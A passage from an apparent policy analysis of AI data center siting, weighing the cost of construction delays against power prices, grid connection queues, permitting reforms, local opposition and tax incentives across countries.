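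The model is less reliable for short delays. The formula gives a loss of about $145 million for three months and $287 million for six, compared with the model's $178 million and $353 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discount cash flows by whole years, so one extra month of delay can push billions of dollars of chip purchases into the next year and make the project look more valuable even though it starts later. They call the results "spiky" for this reason, and a government shouldn't use them to value a reform that saves a month or two.

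### When the price of power matters more

A less valuable data center loses less from a delay but uses just as much electricity, so below a certain value, doubling the price of electricity costs more than waiting a year. The formula gives a threshold of about $7.8 billion for V, the life cycle value, because V × 0.0566 then equals $441 million. If V fell below about $6 billion, losing the state tax breaks would also cost more than a year's delay, provided that the tax breaks were still worth the same amount.

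Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5% more revenue raises life cycle value by about 8.5%, because most costs stay the same and nearly all the extra money is profit. If the relationship also holds in reverse, a fall in revenue of only 13%, equivalent to an initial rental price of $8.70 an hour instead of $10, would reduce the value by 22%, to $7.8 billion.

The comparison also depends on how large a change one chooses for each factor. Electricity prices can more than double from one country to another; British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Their estimated losses rise in proportion to the price, so an American data center that had to pay British prices would lose about $880 million. They estimate that getting power takes about ten months longer in Britain than in the United States, a delay that would cost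 about $470 million by the formula. If data centers pay the industrial average, expensive power is a bigger handicap for Britain than slow connections. This is consistent with the model, but it means the advice to governments to concentrate on speed suits countries with cheap power and long connection queues better than countries with expensive power.

### What AI chips rent for

Much depends on the rental price, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume is $10 an hour. They started from the lowest price they could find in May 2026 for on-demand customers, who pay by the hour without a long commitment. That price was $10.50 at CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips. They lowered it only slightly, to $10, because large customers who sign multi-year contracts pay less, but hyperscalers can often charge more than smaller cloud companies.

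On-demand prices were still at about that level in late 2026, but contract prices appear to be much lower. Spheron's *CoreWeave GPU Pricing 2026* reports that most CoreWeave customers have multi-year contracts and don't pay the list price. Spheron competes with CoreWeave and has a reason to make its prices look high, but on November 6, 2026, Spheron itself charged a similar $10.25 an hour on demand for the B200, the processor used in GB200 racks. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, by the venture capital firm Wing, also puts committed deals for GB200 chips "well below" $10.50. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis uses a retail price of $4.00 an hour in its cost model and estimates that a large hyperscaler pays $1.86 an hour to own and run the chip. The investor Tunguz expected B200 prices on the spot market, where they change daily, to settle above $5 in the summer of 2026.

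These prices are not directly comparable with $10, because a contract may fix the price for years, while the price in the Carnegie model falls. If it fell by 20% a year, for example, a chip that started at $10 an hour would average about $7.40 over four years, and one that started at the break-even price of $8.70 would average about $6.40. On that assumption, doubled electricity prices would cost more than a year's delay would for any data center whose contracts pay less than about $6.40 an hour. SemiAnalysis's price of $4.00 is well below that.

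Extending the model that far from its starting point is risky, though. If the relationship is linear, a 60% fall in revenue would wipe out the data center's entire value, yet by SemiAnalysis's figures the owner would still earn more than twice its costs on every hour sold at $4.00. The two sets of assumptions clearly differ in more than the rental price. It is safer to conclude that time matters most for data centers that can charge on-demand prices, or whose owners would otherwise have to rent chips at those prices. For a data center that relies on long contracts, the price of power could matter at least as much as time.

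Opening a data center early is more valuable when computing capacity is scarce, because the company can fill it immediately at a high price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year rental contracts for the older H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. According to Spheron, CoreWeave's finance chief told investors in early 2026 that the company had sold most of its capacity for the year. If supply caught up with demand, opening early would be worth less and companies would have to give more weight to costs.

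### How far to trust the country ranking

The UAE ranks first, with a life cycle value 3.5% above that of the United States, which is second. Finland and Canada follow, India is fifth and Germany is last. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay, which costs an American data center 5.4% of its value, would drop the United States to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well as the UAE. If American projects became nine months faster, the United States would overtake the UAE, and India would rise to second if it could build a year faster.

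Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the UAE's lead largely to speed, but they estimate that the UAE builds only two months faster than the United States. The delay formula values two months at about 1% of the project's value. Most of the 3.5% lead must therefore come from something else, such as taxes or operating costs, unless annual discounting accounts for part of it. But they note that the research organization GovAI found no substantial cost advantage for the UAE. The ranking also excludes the war with Iran, which they treat in separate scenarios.

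Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the timelines behind the ranking are partly a matter of judgment. For the United States, they began with 20 projects in Epoch AI's data, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with a grid connection. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues have lengthened and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. The five-month adjustment is reasonable, but it is larger than the gap between the timelines for the United States and the UAE. The UAE estimate relies heavily on a forecast for one unfinished campus, and the estimate for grid connections in India relies mainly on two projects by one company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-high confidence in the American figures and moderate-to-low confidence in the others. None of the figures includes the early search for land and permits.

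Revenue is an even larger source of uncertainty. The model assumes the same revenue in every country, but a 2% advantage for the United States would cancel the UAE's lead. To test this assumption, Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Amazon and Google charge for older Nvidia chips in different countries. Most prices were within a 10% band, but South Korean prices were 23% higher. A 10% difference in revenue would change a data center's value by about 17%, more than the gap between the UAE and fifth-placed India. If South Korean data centers earned 23% more, their value would rise by about 39%, and South Korea would probably rank first.

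They conclude only that South Korea could be more competitive than the model suggests. They are right to be careful, since the prices cover running AI models but not training them, and a high price may reflect a local shortage that new data centers would end. Still, the comparison undermines any exact ranking of the leading countries. The model better supports the broader claim that Germany is at a real disadvantage. They estimate that projects there take almost 18 months longer than in the United States.

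The discount rate could also change how the countries rank. Phillips-Robins and colleagues base their 6% rate on the technology companies' finances, but investors often demand a higher return in a country they consider risky. Raising the rate from 6% to 8% reduces the present value of twelve equal annual payments by 10%, so a modest risk premium could outweigh the UAE's whole advantage.

*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does add a risk premium for each country. Its model divides the world into more than 4,000 regions and identifies the cheapest places to put data centers that would otherwise be waiting for a grid connection in 2030, with the computing work sent there over fiber-optic cables. The model favors Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, a list that overlaps with the Carnegie ranking. The United States is not on the list, probably in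 part because the model moves data centers away from congested grids, many of which are American.

Qu and colleagues estimate that moving data centers in this way would lower construction costs by 44–47%. These costs cover items such as the building, cooling and electrical systems. If they are 20–30% of a project's total cost and the chips make up the rest, a 45% saving reduces the total by only 9–14%, which is easier to reconcile with the Carnegie finding that national cost differences matter little. On a site that costs about $4.1 billion, the saving is roughly $370–550 million. The upper end is about what a year's delay costs in the Carnegie model, so construction costs may matter more than Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest when the choice includes the cheapest regions in the world.

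### Why a higher value may not bring more investment

A data center with a life cycle value close to $10 billion is worth building in a slow country as well as a fast one. A company with enough chips, money and staff would build in both. A 5% difference decides the location only when the company has to choose between them, for instance because it can't get enough chips for two sites.

Actual investment is also far more lopsided than the ranking. Finland, Canada and India are all within 5.4% of the United States in the model, yet the United States received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. Companies probably care about things the model leaves out, although they may instead respond very strongly to small differences in value. The model leaves out American export licences, for example, which limit how many chips the UAE can receive however quickly it builds. Companies may also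 prefer to expand where they already have staff, suppliers and customers. If so, a country that matched American timelines would still attract much less investment than the United States, at least at first.

### Where companies have built

Before the AI boom, cloud companies seem to have cared most about cost. Pan Fang and Greenstein (2025), in *Where the Cloud Rests*, studied data centers that opened in the United States in 2018 and 2019. Operators that rent space to many firms tended to build in cities, close to their customers, while cloud providers concentrated their buildings in a few sparsely populated places. According to Rice Business' *Data center location decisions focus on cost and proximity, not job centers*, electricity, land and construction were cheaper there, and good network connections also mattered. These factors mattered more to cloud providers than tax incentives did.

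The emphasis on cheap electricity may reflect a period when companies could compare prices because they expected to get the power. The study therefore doesn't refute the claim that speed comes first today, but it suggests that speed would matter less if grid connections became easy to get again.

More recent plans fit the emphasis on speed better. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) covers 5,105 American data center campuses, including planned ones. Virginia led the country from 2023 to 2025 with around 30 new data centers a year. Texas, which connects large projects to its grid unusually quickly, is due to take the lead, averaging 155 a year from 2028 to 2030. The planned sites are in areas about one-fifth as densely populated as areas without data centers.

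Many of these sites will never open. If companies built everything they have announced, American data centers would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than three times the 606 that the consulting firm McKinsey projects. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues treat their total as an upper limit but think the announcements are still a good guide to where companies will build. The move to Texas doesn't show how much speed matters by itself, because the state has other attractions. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) lists Dallas–Fort Worth among the clusters that grew with help from affordable electricity, fast networks and state tax incentives.

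Ma also reviews earlier work on site selection and ranks power availability first, slightly ahead of network connections. The paper's own data, which compare American counties from 2010 to 2024, show no unusual increase in new power plants in the years before a county got its first data center. Ma takes this as evidence that abundant power was not the main attraction. But a company could have chosen a county because its existing power lines had unused room, which a count of new power plants would miss. Power plant capacity seems to grow about three years after a data center arrives, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

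Companies may rule out most sites for lack of power and compare costs only among the rest, instead of trading delay against cost smoothly as in a financial model. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) maps the land that resembles the places where hyperscalers have already built. Access to transmission lines, the feasibility of a grid connection, cooling, flood risk, terrain and local regulation all restrict the choice, and many of these limits are strict cutoffs. Cheap land, for example, can't make up for having no prospect of a large grid connection. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues in November 2025 that "power rules everything right now". If companies do choose this way, halving a ten-year wait might attract no projects, while a smaller improvement in a country just short of what companies require could attract several.

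Companies also differ in how they choose sites. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that Amazon spreads its sites most widely and follows market demand, while some other companies put more weight on renewable energy or government policy. The study used a language model to help identify AI data centers, so its groupings are rough, but they suggest that a policy designed for one typical hyperscaler will suit some companies much better than others.

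The clearest evidence that companies respond to a national policy comes from laws on personal data. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tracked data center openings in 158 countries. By 2024, 71 of them had adopted rules on sending personal data abroad that were at least as strict as the European Union's. In most countries, openings did not measurably change in response. In economies with large consumer-facing industries, however, openings rose by about a third after the rules tightened. The increase was larger where electricity was cheaper.

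Governments don't adopt such laws at random, so something else could explain the increase. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested this using cryptocurrency mines, which benefit from many of the same industrial policies but don't process personal data. The mines showed no response to the laws, which makes a general push for data centers a less likely explanation. Kässi and Lehdonvirta estimate that the countries that did respond would have about 22% fewer data centers without the laws.

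This result suggests that demand affects where companies build, a factor the Carnegie model holds equal across countries. A government can attract data centers by giving companies a reason to serve its market from inside its borders, but apparently only if the market is attractive enough. Companies may also do less computing overall when the rules make it more expensive. The policy may work less well for the largest AI campuses, because a company that trains a model for customers around the world has less need to be near any one of them than a bank that has to keep its clients' records in the country.

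## Permits and grid connections

A company that has land, money and chips still needs permits and power to open a data center. Governments influence how quickly it gets both, and speeding up the process usually costs the public much less than a tax break. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data center capacity that companies plan to build worldwide by 2030.

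### Why projects wait

Permits for land use, construction and pollution usually come first. In the United States, a project on federal land also needs a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Hyperscalers can often avoid much of the wait for permits by buying sites that already have them. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that specialist firms seek permits for several sites at once and sell the sites that get them to technology companies.

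Getting a grid connection generally takes longer. The developer asks the grid operator for a connection of a certain size, and engineers study whether the grid could carry the extra load safely at times of peak demand. If not, they list the upgrades it would need. Grid operators also have to study new power plants, which have become more numerous because wind and solar projects tend to be smaller than traditional plants. In 2024, new American power projects above 20 MW faced a median wait of 30 months just for approval of their connection requests. Utilities have to serve the customers in their territory, but the IEA (2025) notes that they don't have to do so immediately.

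Speculative requests make the queue longer. A developer may file several for one campus, or file before it has any customers. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) tracks the queue at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. By December 2024, large customers there had asked for 63 GW, about three-quarters of it for data centers. The total was 130 GW four months later and more than 230 GW by January 2026, compared with ERCOT's record demand of 85 GW. Planners who treat all these requests as real will prepare for demand that never arrives, but if they dismiss them, they may leave a real project without power.

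The upgrades that a grid connection study calls for can easily take longer to build than the data center itself, which typically takes one to two years. The United States added an average of 700 miles of transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016. In South Korea, a line meant to bring power from the east coast to the Seoul region by 2019 is eight years behind schedule. New lines and substations also need transformers, which now take two to three years to arrive, according to the IEA. Manufacturers make the largest transformers to order, and only one American company produces the steel they need.

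### How long the wait is in each country

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate time to power from the point when a company has its main permits and knows how it will get electricity. They also list how long new requests wait in the interconnection queue, using figures from the IEA and local reporting.

| Place | Approval to first running chips | Reported wait in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | n/a |
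| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years (California 3, Northern Virginia up to 7) |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | n/a |
| Germany | 42 months | Up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | n/a | Up to 10 years |
| Japan (Kanto region) | n/a | More than 5 years |
| Spain | n/a | 3–5 years |
| Italy, Malaysia | n/a | Under 3 years |
| Australia (Queensland) | n/a | More than 2 years |

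Germany's 42-month average is much shorter than its seven-year grid queue, partly because it includes projects that generate their own power while they wait. The average is also based on completed or announced projects, so it probably misses many that are still in the queue. A company starting in Germany today without a site or a grid connection could wait much longer than 42 months.

Some reported waits for a grid connection are maximums and exaggerate the typical wait. The IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025) gives waits of two to ten years across the European Union, with averages of seven to ten years in the main hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Euronews (2026), citing the think tank Interface, reports thirteen years in the most congested markets. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes British government figures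 that put the longest waits in Britain at fifteen years, after the queue grew by 460% in the first half of 2025.

Waits for grid connections also differ within countries. A connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and five or more in the rest of the United Kingdom. A government that wants data centers quickly may do better to direct companies to regions with shorter waits than to try to fix the whole grid at once.

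The UAE builds quickly because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. An American developer may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Even so, the UAE is estimated to be only two months faster than the United States, so a country can build quickly without autocratic rule.

One comparison by Phillips-Robins and colleagues exaggerates the UAE's advantage. They compare the 1.4 GW first phase of Stargate UAE, which should take about two and a half years, with an entire 720 MW data center in Northumberland, England, which should take nine. The English site is due to be completed in 2036, but its first part is due to start operating in 2030, about three years into the nine-year period.

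### Abilene and Mumbai

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare two finished projects. They write that the first phase of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, came online in thirteen months (sixteen elsewhere in the same paper), while the data center company Colt took six years to open a smaller site in Mumbai.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs the site's history from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. Workers began clearing the land around May 31, 2024. Oracle, which owns the chips, started delivering them in June 2025, about thirteen months later. The first building was fully operational around September 26, 2025, almost sixteen months after clearing began. Some chips may have been running earlier, but sixteen months is the better figure for how long it took to get a working building.

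The six years in Mumbai are counted from when Colt bought the land, so they are not comparable with either of the other numbers. In an appendix, Phillips-Robins and colleagues give roughly three and a half years for Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai, counting from the announcement or the start of construction. Mumbai took about 2.6 times as long as Abilene by that count, and 4.5 times as long counting from the land purchase.

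Abilene also had a head start because a 200 MW substation had been there since 2022. After an expansion in 2024, it could power the first two buildings. A site without a substation would have had to wait for transformers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues credit Texas regulators, who took only eleven days in January 2025 to approve ten gas turbines for the campus, but five of the ten were still under construction when the first building opened. The substation probably sped up the opening more than the permit did.

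The rest of the campus also appears to have been built quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in Abilene had 412 MW of power by May 2026 and 824 MW by November 2026, when the last two of the eight buildings probably began operating. The whole campus took 29 months from the first land clearing, whereas a typical British project needs an estimated 34 months from approval to its first chips.

### Clearing the queue

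The cheapest remedy is to charge developers for a place in the queue. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. At that rate, the 230 GW of requests in Texas would shrink to about 77 GW, which would be far easier to study but still nearly as much as the state's record demand.

The two-thirds figure is an industry estimate, and some of the dropped requests may have been for real projects. A fee that a hyperscaler barely notices could drive out a smaller developer with a good project. Many grid operators therefore also test whether a project is ready. Under a "first ready, first connected" rule, a developer with permits and financing can move ahead of one that applied earlier without them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest publishing current waiting times and spare capacity by region, and perhaps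 letting companies trade places in the queue.

These reforms help most where idle connection requests have reserved capacity that other projects could use. They help much less where the grid is full, because the projects at the front of the queue still need new lines.

### Connecting before the upgrades are finished

Texas lets power plants connect before the necessary grid upgrades are finished, and the grid operator orders them to reduce their output whenever the lines would overload ("connect and manage"). Most American grid operators require the upgrades first ("invest and connect"). Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that projects connect in two to three years in Texas, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. These figures are for power plants, so they are only indirect evidence about data centers, which benefit from the additional electricity.

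Britain introduced a similar reform in 2010 and cut average connection times for power plants by five years. But the grid operator has to compensate plants when it tells them to switch off, which costs customers at least £1 billion a year, and investment in transmission has lagged. Texas pays no compensation, which gives plant owners a reason to avoid crowded parts of the grid.

A data center can get power sooner by accepting a flexible connection, which requires it to draw less when the grid is under strain. The IEA calculates that the existing American power system could absorb up to 70 GW of new data centers if they reduced their demand 1% of the time. Periods of strain would last three to five hours on average, and the grid could usually still supply more than half of a data center's normal power. The owner would therefore have to cut or replace only about 0.3% of the site's annual electricity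 use.

These interruptions cost little. A 100 MW data center running constantly uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, and interruptions would affect 0.3% of that, or about 2,600. The owner could buy extra servers and move the interrupted work to other hours, which the IEA estimates would cost about $700 per megawatt-hour shifted. That comes to about $1.8 million a year, while a one-year delay costs the owner of a similar site more than $500 million. Batteries could be cheaper than extra servers if the owner also used them on ordinary days.

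Few data centers have tried flexible demand (using less grid power when supply is tight) on a large scale. A cloud company can't simply pause a customer's work, and air pollution rules often limit how long backup generators can run. Developers also gain nothing unless grid operators offer them a faster connection in return. Large companies are starting to make such deals. In March 2026 Google announced that it was including 1 GW of flexible demand in its contracts with American utilities.

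The 70 GW figure also overstates how much could connect in practice, because the IEA tested only whether new data centers would raise peak demand on the whole system. A site may be waiting because its local line or substation is full, and spare power elsewhere in the country doesn't help. The site could still connect earlier if it agreed to cut its demand when the local line was heavily loaded.

### Generating power on site

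Many American developers avoid the queue by installing gas turbines or engines on their own sites. In Tennessee, xAI's Colossus data center used more than 400 MW of turbines before it received a 150 MW grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power can let a data center start operating a year or more sooner. They estimate that an American project that waits for the grid takes 30 months, a year less than their German average, so their claim that American timelines would look more like Germany's without on-site power seems exaggerated.

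The IEA, by contrast, doubts that on-site gas will be faster than the grid for many projects. It used satellite images to track 63 planned power plants for data centers, totaling 50 GW. In February 2025, construction had not begun on nearly 90% of that capacity. A year later, it had still not begun on 75%, and the completed share was still about 5%. The IEA expects on-site gas to cover only 6–13% of the growth in American data center capacity to 2030.

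The disagreement is partly about when a developer ordered its equipment. The early projects bought turbines before demand surged. By 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova had sold its entire output through 2028. Analysts who spoke to Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated a wait of two or three years for a large turbine, while the IEA estimated about five. Smaller turbines arrive sooner. A developer who orders a large turbine now might save no time where a grid connection takes one to three years.

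On-site gas is also expensive. A turbine is typically available only 85–95% of the time, so a 1 GW data center needs 1.3–1.7 GW of turbines to match the grid's reliability. The IEA estimates that power from the less reliable turbines costs $180–220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, while large industrial customers in Texas can pay as little as $60 for grid power. For 100 MW of constant use, the difference is about $105–140 million a year. The extra cost is worth paying if it avoids a year's delay and the owner can reuse or sell the turbines afterward. In Europe, where queues are longest and on-site power would save the most time, the estimate rises to $190–300 because gas costs more.

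Cleaner options have drawbacks too. Fuel cells arrive in three to four months but cost much more than turbines. Solar panels with batteries could compete with gas in sunny places such as Spain, Australia and the American Southwest, but they need a lot of land. A solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits were the main obstacle to supplying data centers, so a government that wants companies to use on-site solar has to speed up land permits too.

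### Fast lanes and prepared sites

A fast lane for permits and grid connections lets chosen projects skip ahead in the queue. It shortens the average wait only if the government also adds staff or grid capacity, but it gives officials something valuable to bargain with. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would offer it to data centers that use clean energy, pay for grid upgrades, accept cuts in their power supply or build where the grid has spare capacity.

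Faster permits could also serve national security. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes that the US government choose areas, many of them on federal land, where companies could build clusters of at least 5 GW with faster permits and priority for scarce equipment. In return, the companies would have to protect their AI models against hackers working for foreign governments. A company that pays for such security when its competitors don't risks falling behind them, so the proposal would compensate companies by letting them build faster. It would also rely on emergency exceptions to environmental law, which could provoke local opposition.

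President Trump's order of July 2025 adopted part of this approach. It directed federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and offer federal land, but it couldn't change state and local permits. The quick approval for the turbines in Abilene, for example, came from a Texas agency. Federal rules for connecting large loads could save more time, because companies generally wait longer for power than for permits. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to standardize how customers above 20 MW connect to the transmission grid.

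Data centers that opened in 2026 provide little evidence of whether the July order worked, because at the estimated American pace, a project approved on the day Trump signed it would first run chips around July 2027. Britain announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025, and a typical British project approved that month would open in late 2027. The zones offer faster planning approval, cheaper electricity, and grid connections that the government hopes will come up to five years sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that it was still unclear whether the zones would be as fast as developers hoped.

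France has identified twelve sites where the land permitting is already complete, and four near power stations where it promises "almost immediate grid connection". The four are more promising because developers wait longer for a grid connection than for permits. The twelve may still save developers time, but they would also have to get power there.

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden offer various combinations of low energy taxes, fast permits and grid investment. Finland processes several permits in parallel and has built so much wind power that it often has surplus electricity, although transmission bottlenecks limit where companies can use it. Australia promises regulatory priority to data centers that serve its "national interests", for instance by funding renewable energy and sharing benefits with local communities. Both approaches are sensible, but other governments can't copy Finland's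 surplus just by changing their permit rules, because it took years of investment in power plants.

### What happened when governments restricted data centers

Restrictions on new data centers help show whether grid access steers investment, because they stop new projects more abruptly than a growing queue does. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began to relax the pause in 2022. It later invited applications for another 200 MW, according to the IEA. Developers have proposed more than 6 GW across Southeast Asia, about 30 times as much, and the IEA names Malaysia as a main source of that growth. Many of Malaysia's projects are in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore.

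The pause probably diverted some investment to Johor, which can serve customers in Singapore with little delay. But Malaysia also offered incentives for AI data centers and had a queue of less than three years, and the AI boom would have brought it some projects anyway. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the yearly growth of working rather than proposed capacity in Singapore and Johor, since many proposals will never be built. The IEA's director said in 2025 that data centers could account for as much as a fifth of the growth in Malaysia's electricity demand over five years, according to Digitalisation World's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*.

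V-Dem classifies Singapore as an electoral autocracy and Malaysia as just inside the democratic category, so the pause may have unintentionally helped a democracy when projects moved from Singapore to Johor. However, smugglers apparently also use Malaysia to get chips to China. Singapore has lost little of its standing and was still one of the world's ten largest data center markets in 2024.

Dublin was also in the top ten. Ireland's energy regulator set stricter conditions for new connections in late 2021, and Euronews describes a de facto moratorium in Dublin until 2028. Yet the law blog barnoldlaw (2024) counted 82 data centers in Ireland at the end of 2024, with 14 more under construction and 40 approved. A country's capacity can keep growing for years after it restricts new applications, because projects that already have approval can still go ahead.

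Amsterdam paused new projects too, and some developers are reportedly choosing Belgium over Germany because of the German queue. The IEA expects new hubs in Spain and Finland but finds that most of Europe's announced capacity is still planned for existing hubs. Spain, Finland and Belgium are all democracies, so moving a project there from Dublin or Amsterdam doesn't change the total capacity in democracies, though moving it out of Europe might. Europe's share of the world's data center capacity fell from more than 25% in 2015 to 15% in 2024, as capacity in the United States and China grew faster. The restrictions can explain only part of that decline because the period includes years before they began.

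Many companies seem willing to build in established clusters despite long queues. Waits in Northern Virginia reach seven years, but practically all the projects planned there are in or next to the existing cluster. Worldwide, about 65% of the capacity under construction is in established clusters, as is nearly 55% of the capacity announced but not started. These figures suggest that companies will put up with a long wait for good networks, skilled workers and nearby customers. They don't prove that waiting is harmless, since popular places have long queues because so many companies want to build there. Some of the projects may also have joined the queue years ago.

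A government can also attract more projects than its grid can serve. The Canadian province of Alberta courted data centers so successfully that developers requested 16 GW of power, more than the province's peak demand. The grid operator then imposed a temporary limit of 1.2 GW to keep the system reliable.

### Local opposition and moratoria

Residents may oppose a data center even where the permit office is well run. In the second quarter of 2025, concerns about local effects blocked or delayed 20 American projects with an estimated investment of $98 billion, according to the IEA. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so the total overstates the lost investment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a planned site, banned future data centers, and that Michigan residents opposed another of OpenAI's planned sites.

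In 2026, legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma proposed bills to block new data center development, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought in June that the broadest proposals were unlikely to pass, but they took the public anger behind them seriously.

Residents object partly because cooling units and backup generators make constant noise, and because they fear that the huge buildings will lower the value of their homes. The IEA says that jobs and tax revenue usually leave the community better off overall, but this may not satisfy the people who live closest. On-site gas plants strengthen their complaint. Google is building one for a Texas data center that could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. A government that encourages on-site generation to avoid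 the grid queue may therefore lose some of the time it saves to lawsuits and protests.

Other residents expect their electricity bills to rise. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, whether they do depends on the local grid and on who pays for upgrades. A large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs if the grid has spare generating capacity. If supply is tight, it may force the utility to invest in new plants and lines. Other customers may then have to pay for equipment nobody needs if the data center uses less power than it asked for. The concern is therefore most justified where supply is tight, and regulators can reduce the risk by making developers pay for the upgrades up front.

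Many people also fear that AI will take their jobs. Local permitting can't resolve that fear, but a local data center is one of the few parts of the AI industry that voters can stop. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that halting construction would give up the benefits of AI and let authoritarian competitors take the lead. They would rather critics demand better terms from developers, and they suggest spreading data centers among several democracies so that no community feels it carries the whole burden.

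The argument that a data center moratorium would help authoritarian competitors applies much more to a national moratorium than to a local one. A company that can't build in Georgia may go to Texas, which doesn't change how much compute the United States hosts. A national ban would send projects to other countries. Canada and Finland would be attractive, but so would the UAE, whose rulers can override local objections. State bans could have a similar effect if enough states passed them, since American projects have been fast largely because developers can choose the most welcoming states.

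## Tax breaks, subsidies and tariffs

A government that can't connect a data center quickly can try to compensate the owner by taxing it less, selling it cheap electricity or paying part of the construction cost. American states have offered such incentives since the 2000s, mainly by exempting servers from sales tax, so most of the evidence on whether companies respond comes from them. The exemptions probably attract some investment, but estimates of the share of data center investment they caused range from none to nearly all.

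### How each policy changes a project's accounts

A sales-tax exemption makes equipment cheaper. Virginia's state sales tax is 4.3%, and local and regional taxes can bring the total to 6% or more, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by the state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, a 100 MW AI site contains about $2.7 billion of computing equipment, so a 6% tax would add about $160 million. The owner would pay the tax again each time it replaced the chips. Buying three sets over twelve years would bring the total to just under $400 million in today's money, assuming the same price each time and a 6% discount rate. The owner could deduct the tax from its taxable profits, which would lower the real cost, so this rough calculation agrees well with the $338 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate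 for typical state tax breaks.

Faster depreciation lets a company pay tax later but doesn't reduce the total. A company normally deducts the cost of a server from its profits over several years, but American law now lets it deduct the whole cost at once. If it saves $100 in tax immediately, instead of $20 a year for the next five years, it gains about $16 at a 6% discount rate. The rule is therefore worth only $61 million for a site that costs billions.

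A tax holiday exempts a project's profits from corporate tax for a fixed period. It gives the most help to the projects that need it least, because a very profitable data center saves the most tax and one that makes a loss saves nothing.

Cheaper electricity lowers running costs whether or not the site makes a profit. In the Carnegie model, a 25% change in the American power price is worth about $110 million over the life of a 100 MW site. That is less than the $178 million cost of a three-month delay. At British prices, the same percentage discount would be worth roughly three times as much, so the discounted electricity in Britain's AI Growth Zones could matter more than a similar offer in Texas.

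A grant pays part of the construction cost directly, and its value doesn't depend on later profits. Virginia has relied much less on grants than on its exemption. Its data centers received about $17 million from other grant and tax credit programs and roughly $400 million from the exemption, according to JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019).

A tariff on servers has the opposite effect of a subsidy because it makes equipment more expensive only in the country that imposes it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 5% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan would cost an American site $43 million if buyers bore 60% of it, and that a 20% tariff would cost $172 million. If a 20% tariff applied to all $2.7 billion of the site's computing equipment, and buyers again bore 60%, the price would rise by 12%, or about $330 million for the first set of chips. Replacing the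 chips twice would bring the total to nearly $800 million before tax deductions, well above the $543 million cost of a one-year delay.

In January 2026 the Trump administration imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of semiconductors but exempted chips for American data centers. Without that exemption, the federal government would have taxed investment that state governments were subsidizing.

### What it would cost to make up for Germany's delays

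In the Carnegie model, a delay of eighteen months, the extra time a German project takes, would cost a 100 MW American site $877 million. A German site would probably lose somewhat less because it is worth less, but the loss would be of the same order of magnitude. Based on the American figure, Germany would have to pay about $8.8 million per megawatt to offset the delay, or $8.8 billion for a 1 GW campus, which is about a fifth of the cost of building and equipping it.

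This assumes that the government pays when the project is approved. If it waited until the first chips were running, 42 months later, it would have to pay nearly $1.1 billion for the 100 MW site. The subsidy would be about $105 million a year if spread over twelve years.

The usual tax and energy policies are too small to cover what Germany would need. Free electricity, worth about $441 million at American prices, would cover half of it. A tax holiday like India's, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value at more than $500 million for an eligible site, would cover somewhat more than half.

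The subsidy would be smaller if data centers became less profitable, but it would not make the chips run sooner. An owner that rents out computing power might accept money as compensation for the delay, but a developer racing to train its next model might not. Germany would also go without the compute for those eighteen months.

### What Virginia's exemption has cost and attracted

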